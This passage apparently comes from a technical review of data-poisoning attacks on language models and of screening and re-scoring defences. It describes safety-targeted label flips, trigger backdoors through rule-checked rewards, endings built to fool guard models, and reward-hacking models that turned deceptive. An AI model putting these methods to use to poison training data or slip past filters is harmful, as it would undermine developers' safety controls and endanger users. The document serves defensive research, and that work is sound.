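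False statements in plain text also have little effect on broad test scores. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". This was continued pretraining, or further next-token prediction on new text, so there were no labels in the usual sense. With 1,000 such sentences for each fact, all eight models preferred the false capital in over 95% of direct tests. They tested one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on MMLU, a broad exam of 14,042 questions. It scored 4.4 points lower than before training, but only 0.3 points lower than a control trained on the true capitals. With a false fact about the spleen, the corresponding losses were 8.0 and 0.2 points, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

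The damage also extended beyond the direct question. In a game that required the models to use what they knew about capitals, false training lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points compared with the truthful controls. Gemma-2-9B lost the most accuracy, but it picked the planted capital only 10.3 points more often, so many of its new errors were other mistakes. Checking only whether a model repeats the planted falsehood would therefore underestimate the damage.

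*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) reports a clearer case of ability falling further than safety. Qwen2.5 models were trained on mixtures of true and false facts. With 10% false statements, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time, and with 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. Commonsense reasoning got much worse at every level of poisoning, while a control trained on true facts lost only a little reasoning ability. Scores on two alignment benchmarks didn't change significantly in six of eight comparisons.

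Their claim that alignment held needs some qualification. One of the two benchmarks, TruthfulQA, measures truthfulness rather than refusal. The fully poisoned models also did worse than the originals in separate tests with malware requests and instructions hidden in the input. Safety still held up better than task accuracy, but not by as much as the benchmarks suggest.

### Flipped preferences

In October 2024, Fu, Sharma and colleagues published PoisonBench, a benchmark that tests how vulnerable language models are to poisoned data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites it. More recent experiments on preference labels show that the effect of poisoning depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips.

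Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs, nearly all concerned with safety. They flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, choosing the pairs in three ways. One was at random. Another took the pairs in which an honestly trained reward model saw the largest gap between the two answers. The third used a sparse autoencoder to find features of the reward model related to safety, and took the pairs that did most to teach safe behaviour. They then measured how often each new reward model picked the better answer on RewardBench, a set of test pairs with known answers. These are the results in percent, with 5% of the labels flipped:

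| Labels flipped | Safety, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 1B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| Largest reward gap | 77.7 | 81.1 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| Chosen for safety | 71.8 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 90.5 |

Random flips barely affected safety at any of the rates tested. Chat quality also held up at rates up to 2.5%, but at 5% both models lost about five points, contrary to Shi and colleagues' claim that it was barely affected. It is odd that flipping pairs in a safety dataset hurt chat more than safety. Perhaps the many unflipped pairs about safety outweighed the flipped ones, while judgments of ordinary conversation were easier to disturb because they depend on less direct evidence. Flipping the pairs with the largest reward gaps damaged both abilities, chat much more than safety.

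Only the flips that targeted safety had the same pattern of effects as harmful answers. On the scale used earlier, with guessing at 50%, they removed 49% of the possible safety in the smaller model and 44% in the larger one, while chat scores rose slightly. Changing only 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered safety from 92.3% to 83.1% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 86.9% in the larger one.

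The experiment used the same kind and number of wrong labels in every case, so only the choice of pairs determined whether safety or chat quality fell further. Careless annotators are more likely to produce errors like the random flips, though real mistakes tend to cluster on difficult pairs. The scores are also for reward models, and Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that the damage to a finished assistant may be smaller.

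A theoretical result helps to explain why an untargeted attacker needs so many flips. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO in a simplified model whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features. Flipping one label always shifts the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by the same amount, whatever the current weights are. The shift has a length of at most 2β, where β is the strength setting in the DPO loss. To make training settle on a model of the attacker's choosing, the flips have to cancel the gradient *g*† that the honest data would produce at that model. The number of flips must therefore satisfy

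$$|\mathcal{F}| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert_2}{2\beta}$$

If β is 0.1 and the gradient has length 40, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. The loss is summed over all pairs, so doubling the honest data roughly doubles the gradient and the minimum number of flips. But honest data without the trigger should do little to counter behaviour that depends on it. This may be why backdoors need a certain number of poisoned examples, while ordinary wrong labels need to make up a certain share of the data. However, the bound doesn't distinguish between the two, and real language models are far more complex than this.

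Shi and colleagues also used their safety score to clean the data. They removed the pairs with the lowest scores, which contributed least to safety or worked against it, instead of flipping those with the highest. Removing 4% raised safety from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one, and chat scores rose by more than a point in both. Removing 4% at random gave safety scores of 93.0% and 94.3%. The gains were smaller when they removed more, up to 10%, probably because they began to remove useful borderline cases.

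That experiment cleaned the original dataset, which had whatever errors it came with but no planted flips. In principle, the same method should remove planted flips too. Flipping a pair reverses the sign of its score, so the pairs an attacker flipped because they scored highest would now score lowest and be removed first. This requires a reliable reward model to compute the scores, and a developer who trained it on the same poisoned labels couldn't be sure it was reliable.

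### False rewards

An attacker who controls the reward can remove refusals without writing any harmful answers. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five open models on 64 harmful requests with no answers attached. On one set of test requests, the share of answers graded most harmful rose from 3–34% before training to 90–96% afterwards. Supervised training on the same 64 requests with harmful answers attached raised the share to 75–83%.

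General ability mostly held up under the reinforcement learning attack. Average accuracy on sentiment, news topics and mathematics stayed level or rose in four of the models, and fell from 81.0% to 75.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The supervised attack lowered accuracy by 14 points in that model and by 12 in Llama-3-8B. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already tends to produce, which may be why it disturbed other skills less. The KL divergence from the original model was a poor indicator of the damage. On harmful prompts, it was 0.03 after reinforcement learning and 0.18 after supervised tuning, although reinforcement learning had done more damage. The KL penalty did not prevent the attack. With the penalty in place, Llama-3-8B's rate across both sets of test requests was still 87% or 94%, depending on how Liu and colleagues applied it.

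The name *HarmRLVR* refers to verifiable rewards, but the reward came from another language model's judgement of how harmful each response was, and the attacker chose that judge. This setup represents an attacker retraining a model they control, rather than one slipping a few false labels into another developer's data. It therefore can't show whether an attacker could exploit a rule-based checker.

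Guo and colleagues tested that case directly, leaving the checker alone and poisoning only the questions. They added their 200 examples to between 8,000 and 13,000 clean ones, and repeated the experiment with five models in mathematics, science and coding. When the trigger was present, attack success was 41 to 65 points higher than in the clean-tuned controls. (The average is 54 points, although the figure in the abstract is a 73% average loss of safety.) Task accuracy was at most 0.4 points below the control's, and safety without the trigger was within 0.6 points of the control's.

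The checker worked correctly throughout, but it checks only the final answer, so a harmful response can earn the full reward if it also contains the right answer. Sanderson and colleagues point out that rule-checked rewards prevent attacks through poisoned preferences. But these rewards don't make it safe to accept questions from strangers.

Rewards for wrong answers can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that preferred wrong answers about code, health, law or car maintenance, and many of these runs produced significant misalignment. The misalignment was stronger in a version of the model without safety training, unlike in the supervised experiments. The models became less coherent as training went on, so Wang and colleagues tested earlier copies that were still coherent. A reward carries much less information than a written answer,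 which suggests that this broad change in behaviour is easy for a model to learn. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks by exploiting accidental faults in a checker became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

### Which falls further

The effect of poisoned data seems to depend more on what the data contradicts than on whether it is an answer, a preference or a reward. Poison aimed at refusals lowers safety and usually does little harm to task accuracy, while wrong task answers mainly lower task accuracy until they make up most of the data. Medical advice is hard to classify because a wrong answer is both a safety failure and a task failure. The studies below used different tests, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

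| Kind of poison | Study | Effect on safety | Effect on task or general ability | Which fell further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 10% of 2,500 examples | Ham and colleagues | Harmful-response rate 63%, against 4% with filtered data | Mathematics accuracy 2 points higher than with filtered data | Safety |
| Obviously wrong answers, 75% of the data | Ouyang and colleagues | 0% to 9.5% of answers to unrelated questions harmful | 29% to 58% of task answers bad | Task |
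| Wrong medical advice, 100% of the data | Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o's dangerous drug recommendations up 60 points | Benchmarks between 6.5 points lower and 2.7 higher, but the advice itself failed | Safety, if benchmarks measure the task |
| False facts in plain text | Churina and colleagues | Alignment benchmarks mostly unchanged | Commonsense reasoning much worse | Task |
| Random preference flips, 5% | Shi and colleagues | Within 1 point of the original | Chat score 4 to 5 points lower | Task |
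| Preference flips chosen for safety, 5% | Shi and colleagues | About 20 points lower | Chat score 1 to 2 points higher | Safety |
| Rewards for harmful answers | Liu and colleagues | Most harmful grade on 90% to 96% of requests, up from 3% to 34% | Accuracy between 6 points lower and 8 higher | Safety |
| Backdoor through rule-checked rewards, 200 examples | Guo and colleagues | Attack success 41 to 65 points higher with the trigger, safety unchanged without it | Accuracy between 0.4 points lower and 1.4 higher | Safety, but only with the trigger |

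## Screening the data before training

A guard model can detect and remove harmful answers, but wrong answers, flipped preferences and triggered examples may contain nothing that it would flag. Quality filters also remove openly harmful examples, but the ones they keep can still weaken refusals, according to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026). Other screening methods measure how far an example stands out from the rest of the data, or how it would change the model, rather than whether the text looks dangerous.

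### Fifty poisoned examples in ten thousand

Poisoned examples are usually rare, which makes even a good detector's flags unreliable. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 90% of the poisoned examples and 5% of the good ones. The chance that a flagged example is poisoned is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 50}{0.9 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 9{,}950} = \frac{45}{542.5} \approx 8\%$$

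so about eleven in twelve flagged examples are good. Deleting everything flagged costs 5% of the good data, which most tasks can spare, and leaves five poisoned examples.

Whether five poisoned examples are few enough depends on the attack. The curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama backdoors puts attack success at about 86% with 50 poisoned examples in 10,000, about 70% with 25, and about 1% with five. The exact figures are uncertain, but a detector that finds half the poison may achieve very little.

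The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which good examples a detector flags. Suppose 200 of the good examples are refusals of harmful requests, and the detector flags 60% of those and 4% of the other good examples. The overall rate is still about 5%, but a developer who deletes the flagged examples loses 120 of the 200 that teach the model to refuse.

Counting flags by supplier helps find poisoned examples that are concentrated in one supplier's data. A batch of 500 good examples should produce about 25 flags, give or take five. If all 50 poisoned examples came from one supplier's batch of 500, that batch would produce about 68. An unusual writing style could also raise the count, so a high count is a reason to inspect the batch but doesn't prove an attack.

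### Unusually high loss

The signal that takes the least compute is the training loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the supplied answer. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over roughly 5,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned with wrong labels. They then computed the loss on every example and removed the 6.3% with the highest loss, which eliminated half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time instead of 92.8%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3%.

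Screening by loss needs only a short trial run and one pass through the data, but how well it works depends heavily on when the trial run stops. With a model trained for six passes, Wan and colleagues would have had to delete 53.2% of the data to remove half of the poison, because the model had learned the false labels and the poisoned examples no longer had a high loss. With an untuned model, they would have had to delete 22.4%, because many good examples had a high loss too. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't easily tell when to stop the trial run.

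Some poisoned data hardly stands out. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), ten parties trained a model jointly, and two of them taught it to refuse questions on a chosen topic. The attack got past four defences meant to screen out suspicious changes to the weights. The study's proposed explanation is that making a safety-trained model refuse takes a smaller change than making it give a new kind of answer. The poisoned examples may therefore not have an unusually high loss either.

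### Influence on a bad answer

Influence functions estimate how much a particular output would change if the developer added or removed one training example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this statistical method to machine learning. The idea is easiest to see for a single training step. Let *g_z* be the gradient of the loss on a training example *z*, and *g_q* the gradient on a bad answer *q* that the developer wants to explain. A step of size η on *z* moves the weights by −η*g_z*, which changes the loss on *q* by approximately

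$$-\eta\, g_q^\top g_z$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss on *q* falls, which means that training on *z* makes the bad answer more probable. Influence functions add a correction for the curvature of the training loss:

$$\text{influence}(z, q) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

*H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. It has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large language model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses an approximation called EK-FAC to make the calculation practical for models with billions of parameters. Many researchers drop *H* and compare only the gradients.

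Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 41,700 others, some of which were refusals of unsafe requests. Tracing the model's harmful answers back to the training data worked badly because most words in a long harmful answer are ordinary and obscure the signal. The researchers therefore used a guard model and human checks to find a few unsafe training examples, then ranked the rest of the data by how closely its gradients matched those of the unsafe examples.

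With one of the two unsafe collections, the gradient ranking and a ranking by the guard model alone each had 57 unsafe examples in the top 100. But when Pan and colleagues deleted each top 100 and retrained Llama-3-8B, attack success was 5% (one of 20 test prompts) with the gradient ranking and 50% (ten of 20) with the guard model's, the same as with no deletion. The two lists may have contained different unsafe examples or different good ones. With the other collection, the gradient ranking found 51 of 97 unsafe examples, and attack success fell only from 93.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two prompts out of 30.

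These methods used to take too much computation to run on large datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (October 2026) scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and stored those gradients in compressed form. They then deleted the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of a collection of unsafe answers, and trained larger models on the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker appended an optimised string of characters. The middle column shows the results when a language model chose which 20% to delete by reading the text.

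| Model trained | All data | Language model's choice deleted | Gradient method's choice deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

General ability scores mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The safety gain is real but modest relative to the nearly 188,000 examples deleted. Nobody had deliberately poisoned Tulu 3. The deleted examples included many simple coding tasks and records of programs that had crashed, which few people would suspect of making a model less safe. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they haven't tested this.

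They also tried the method on emergent misalignment. In a Mistral model already tuned on insecure code, there was an 86.5% chance that a random insecure example matched the model's harmful answers more closely than a random secure one. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Results for backdoors are less encouraging. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that standard influence functions fail to identify poisoned examples accurately in deep networks. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they worked well when the data contained a single trigger but much less well when it contained several. A more basic problem is that the method needs a bad answer to trace, and a backdoor produces none until someone happens on the trigger. The method is therefore better suited to investigating a known incident than to screening a dataset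 before training.

### Distance in the model's representations

Each layer of a model turns a text into a list of numbers called a representation. Texts that the model processes in similar ways have similar representations. Comparing representations requires no gradients, so it takes less computation than calculating influence.

A developer with no known bad examples can look for outliers, examples that are far from the rest. This fails if the poison resembles the honest data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes such a case, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 good ones about mathematics. It tested three outlier detectors in several configurations. Most found no poison, and the best missed more than half of it.

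A developer who has some bad examples can look for others with similar representations. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared this approach with gradient methods by hiding 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They scored each method's ranking of the data by its average precision, which is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe, averaged over every possible cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one less than 0.01. With Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity scored 0.989, compared with 0.627 for LESS, a gradient method.

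When Jiao and colleagues added about a hundred refusals of harmful requests to the data, the scores fell to 0.585 and 0.372. A refusal and a harmful answer can share almost the same prompt, and both methods confused the two. Some guard models could still distinguish them, and the best stayed above 0.8. A developer who adds refusals to the data to protect safety therefore risks deleting them by screening with either of the first two methods.

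Jiao and colleagues also deleted the top 30 examples in each ranking and retrained, this time without the added refusals. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate (in percent) with each of the three unsafe collections.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe examples (control) | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| All unsafe examples | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
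| 30 deleted by representation similarity | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| 30 deleted by LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |

The worse detector produced the safer model in every comparison. Each comparison is weak evidence because the held-out sets had only 10 to 30 prompts, but Pan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. This is possibly because selecting by gradients favours the examples that would change the model most, and those matter more than others that are just as easy to recognise.

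LESS took nine GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, and plain gradient comparison took eight. EK-FAC took 12 hours for a 1-billion-parameter model, and Jiao and colleagues couldn't scale it to the larger one.

Other methods use only the parts of a representation most relevant to safety. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), or LARF, compares examples with safe and unsafe reference sets at the layers most sensitive to safety. *DataShield* (2026) builds on the observation that a model tuned on harmless data still recognises harmful requests but becomes more compliant in general. It finds the direction in the representations that separates compliance from refusal and flags the examples with the strongest signal along it.

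### How an example moves the parameters

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, which found that tuning on harmless data moves a model's weights towards harmful directions, turns that finding into a score for each example. The method begins by tuning one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on preferences for safe ones. The change in each copy's weights gives a danger direction and a safety direction. The method then computes how a single training step on example *z* would change each weight matrix *m*, scales that change Δ*W_m* to length 1, and measures how much further it points towards danger than towards safety:

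$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

Without the scaling, short answers get high scores whether or not they are risky. The method requires two tuned copies of the model and one gradient for each example.

To test the score, the study ranked two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, by risk. It took five groups of 1,000 examples from each, ranging from highest to lowest risk, and tuned a separate model on each group. The attack success rates for Dolly are shown below, in percent. The reward model is an ordinary one that scores how safe the text is.

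| Model | Scoring method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Parameter movement | 71 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | LARF | 84 | 71 | 13 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 60 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Parameter movement | 45 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LARF | 1 | 3 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Reward model | 44 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

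A good score should produce rates that fall steadily from left to right. Parameter movement did so in 10 of 12 tests across three models, two datasets and two choices of danger direction. LARF did so in none of its six tests, although it separated the highest and lowest groups better than parameter movement for Qwen3-8B on Dolly. The reward model did so only once, but its average gap between the highest and lowest groups was 44 points, compared with 50 for parameter movement. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also ranked the data correctly for the 32-billion-parameter version, so a developer could screen data with a smaller model than the one it plans to tune.

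These tests used only harmless data, so it is unclear how well the score would find an attacker's examples. A backdoor that inserts a brand name, for instance, need not move the weights towards general harmfulness. *GradSentry* (2026) uses a different property of the gradient and needs no danger direction. It assumes that an ordinary example changes the weights in a few main directions, while a backdoor example changes them in more directions because it has to teach both the task and the link to the trigger. Reddy and colleagues point out that such filters target backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response, so they may miss emergent misalignment, which has neither.

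### An attack that changes only labels

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested screening as a defence against FLIP, an attack on image classifiers that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. The attacker relabelled 1,500 (3%) of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The trigger, a faint wave pattern, appeared in none of the training photographs, but when it was added to test photographs of trucks, the trained network classified 99.7% of them as deer. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.6% to 89.5%, a drop that a developer might blame on careless labelling.

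A label audit needs features that describe the images, a rule that scores each label against those features, and a decision about how many images to delete. Dey and Islam varied these one at a time. One of their rules compares each image with its nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar features, and scores it by the share of those neighbours with a different label. If an image of a truck is labelled "deer" and 18 of its 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "truck", it scores at least 0.9.

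The choice of features made the biggest difference. In an attack that made the network classify dogs as cats, Dey and Islam measured how often a flipped label scored higher than a correct one (AUROC). Features from the poisoned network gave 0.546, barely better than guessing. Features from DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on these labels, gave 0.967. The same network trained on clean labels reached 0.995, so its features work well until training fits them to the false labels. Wan and colleagues had the same problem after six passes.

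The result can be the reverse for rules that ignore labels. One such rule, which checks for two clusters within a class, worked much better on the poisoned network's features because that network had learned to respond to the trigger.

Dey and Islam retrained the network after each deletion because detection scores were a poor guide to the final model. In the dog attack, Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, had an AUROC of 0.959, and a rule that compares each image with the average features of each class had 0.951. Both then deleted the same number of images, but the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average rule. AUROC depends on how a method ranks all 50,000 images, but deletion removes only the few thousand ranked highest, and the class-average rule had placed far more of the flipped labels in that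 group.

The table shows the downside of cleaning the data. SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's designers recommend, searches the poisoned network's features. The last two columns are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
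| Trucks as deer | Class averages, DINOv2 features | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages, DINOv2 features | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

The attacker flipped only 1,500 labels, so at least 1,481 of the 2,981 images deleted in the truck attack were good. Accuracy still rose, because losing those images hurt less than training on the false labels. With hindsight, a smaller cut would have caught 90% of the flips while deleting only 69 good images. To catch as many, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 good images, and filtering by the poisoned network's loss had to delete 14,382. Including the final training, the DINOv2 audit takes only 8% longer than training the network once, while SPECTRE takes twice as long because it has to train a poisoned network first.

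Dogs were harder to screen than trucks because some dogs look enough like cats that a false label matches their neighbours' labels. A quarter of the attack survived screening, although a network trained on clean data already mistakes about 6% of the triggered dogs for cats. The class-average rule caught only 1.4% of the flipped labels when an attacker who knew the rule chose them to avoid it, while the simpler neighbour rule caught 58.5% of the same flips.

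Dey and Islam tested one dataset and one network, and DINOv2 was already very good at recognising this kind of photograph. Their figures may therefore not carry over to language models, but the main lesson probably does. A developer checking a text classifier's labels would do better to compute representations with the reference model than with one tuned on the suspect labels. Open-ended answers are harder to check this way because they don't fall into classes.

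### Harm that no single example shows

In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed on OpenAI's fine-tuning service that training examples can each look harmless and still do harm together.

This limits every method that scores each example separately. Influence estimates, for example, add up the effects of individual examples to get the effect of a group, which is wrong when those effects depend on one another. In homeopathic learning, the effect of the poisoned examples also depends on the clean ones around them.

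A developer could instead judge whole batches by training once on all the data, then retraining with each supplier's data left out in turn, and comparing the results. For the garden retailer's twelve annotators and four resellers, that means 17 training runs, and more if the retailer wants to average out random variation between runs. The comparison would still reveal only the behaviour that the retailer's tests trigger.

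## Re-scoring training examples with a trusted model

Screening flags examples that appear unusual or influential, so it may miss carefully designed poison that appears to be neither. Re-scoring instead scores the training data with a model that the developer believes the attacker hasn't influenced. The scores determine how much the tuned model learns from each example, regardless of the supplier's label. Methods range from dropping whole examples to weighting each token separately.

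### Dropping examples

A guard model can check every request and answer in a dataset and discard those it judges unsafe. How well this works depends on how many harmful examples it misses. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a dataset of only harmful requests with compliant answers. In some runs, the researchers added a misleading ending to each answer to make it look safe. The model's safety score, the percentage of its responses to AdvBench (a set of harmful requests) that GPT-4o judged safe, was 90% before tuning.

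| Guard model | Training answers | Harmful examples missed (%) | Safety score after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered | 100 | 3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | Unaltered | 3 | 79 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Unaltered | 18 | 56 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Misleading ending | 22 | 27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | Misleading ending | 34 | 15 |

Missing 3% of the examples lowered the safety score by 11 points, and missing 18% lowered it by 34. But the miss rate doesn't fully explain the drops in safety. The misleading ending raised Llama Guard's miss rate by only four points, yet the safety score halved. The examples that got through may have been more damaging, or chance in training may have contributed.

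Each ending was designed to fool one family of guard models and worked less well on the other. The ending that made Granite Guardian miss 34% of the examples left Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate almost unchanged at 19%. A developer could therefore run guard models from two makers and drop any example that either one flags, though this would also discard more legitimate examples.

Because every example was harmful, the filtered models trained only on examples the guard model had missed. Adding harmless data didn't soften the effect. When the researchers mixed 5% harmful examples into school mathematics problems and filtered with Granite Guardian, the safety score was only 55%. They didn't report a run on mathematics alone, so it isn't clear how much the mathematics problems contributed to the low score.

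If an annotator hid 50 backdoor examples among the garden retailer's 40,000 supervised answers, a guard model that missed 34% of them would let 17 through, and one that missed 18% would let nine through. Attack success would be about 38% with 17 examples and 6% with nine, according to the curve that Souly and colleagues fitted.

Ham and colleagues got much better results from filtering, with harmful-response rates below 5% even when half the data was harmful. But they had fine-tuned their guard model on examples from BeaverTails, the collection that also supplied the poison. A developer rarely has such a close match. In a separate test, an ordinary Llama Guard 3 8B scored 64% on BeaverTails requests and 9% on requests that an automated attack had disguised. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct.)

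Their own filter, the refusal teacher, scored 93% and 82% on the same two tests. It is a safety-trained model that they tuned on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. They used the difference between its average internal representations of the two kinds of request as a direction associated with refusal. The filter drops a training example if its request's representation points closely enough in that direction.

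The teacher also has a second job. The model being tuned is a base model without safety training, and it learns to refuse by matching the teacher's probabilities on a separate set of safety examples. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \omega_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_j)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_j)\big)$$

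where ℓ is the ordinary supervised loss, ω_i is 0 for a dropped example and 1 for the rest, *j* runs over the *M* safety examples, and α sets the strength of the second term.

These are the results, in percent, for Llama3-8B when half of the 1,000 training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems:

| What was tuned | Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model, no filter | 71.3 | 37.1 |
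| Safety-trained model, matched guard model as filter | 1.5 | 38.1 |
| Base model with safety examples mixed in, no teacher | 7.3 | 44.4 |
| Base model with refusal teacher | 0.9 | 44.8 |

Most of the improvement over the first row comes from starting with the base model and mixing in safety examples, which raised accuracy by seven points and removed most of the harm. However, what looks like the same set-up elsewhere in the study gave a harmful-response rate of 15.7%. The teacher accounts for the remaining reduction in harm, probably mostly through its filter. At a 10% poison rate, filtering alone lowered the harmful-response rate from 2.0% to 0.6%, whereas matching the teacher's probabilities without filtering gave a rate of 2.2%.

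The filter checks only the requests, so it would keep a harmless question with a dangerous answer, such as the wrong medical advice described earlier, and drop a harmful request followed by a proper refusal. It also wrongly dropped 23% of the honest general-instruction examples and 2% of the honest mathematics problems.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues for stronger safety training before any outside data arrives, because filters also miss harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals.

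### Replacing the answer

Dropping an example also discards anything useful in it. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) instead replaced every training example, suspicious or not, with a language model's rewrite before tuning. For each example, they gave the rewriter safety instructions and the most similar texts from a collection of harmless ones. The rewriter was an 8-billion-parameter model whose tendency to refuse had been removed, presumably because an ordinary assistant might decline to work on harmful text.

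They tested two kinds of poison on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The first consisted of five backdoor attacks. The second followed Bowen and colleagues and used 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, with no trigger. The table shows the percentage of the tuned models' answers that were harmful, averaged over the four models.

| Training data | Backdoors, with the trigger | Harmful examples without a trigger |
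|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| Paraphrased | 41.0 | 61.9 |
| Rewritten with safety instructions only | 40.2 | 59.8 |
| Rewritten with safety instructions and harmless texts | 30.7 | 31.1 |

Paraphrasing alone nearly halved the success of the backdoors, probably because new wording breaks the link between trigger and answer. It did little against harmful examples without a trigger, since a paraphrased harmful answer is still harmful. For those, the harmless texts accounted for most of the improvement. Halloran and Bhatt prove that such texts make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much.

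Nearly a third of harmful requests still succeeded after the best rewriting, compared with an average of 13% before tuning. The comparison doesn't include a model tuned only on clean data, so the clean data may have caused some of that gap.

Rewriting adds fairly little time, lengthening the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes in one timed example. Across seven benchmarks of general ability, models tuned on a rewritten version of LIMA, a small set of high-quality instructions, scored on average between 0% and 2.4% higher, in relative terms, than models tuned on the original. But LIMA was unpoisoned, and the benchmarks don't test whether the rewriter preserves the facts in each answer. The garden retailer would need to check that rewriting hadn't changed the dose of a pesticide.

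### Weighting whole examples

A developer who isn't sure about an example can keep it but give it less weight. One study allows a direct comparison between this and dropping. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) gives each training example a weight so that the weighted dataset lies close to a trusted set and far from a harmful one. It minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{OT}(P_w, Q) - \lambda\,\text{OT}(P_w, M)$$

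where *P_w* is the weighted data, *Q* is a set of 50 trusted examples from the same task, and *M* is a set of 5,000 harmful ones. OT, the optimal transport distance, is the smallest total cost of moving the weight of one set onto the other. The cost of moving between two examples depends on how much their representations differ in the safety-trained model before tuning.

The researchers could then use the same weights to drop the lowest-ranked 20% of the data, reweight all of it, or do both. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest general instructions. A language model scored harm from 0 to 1 and helpfulness out of 5.

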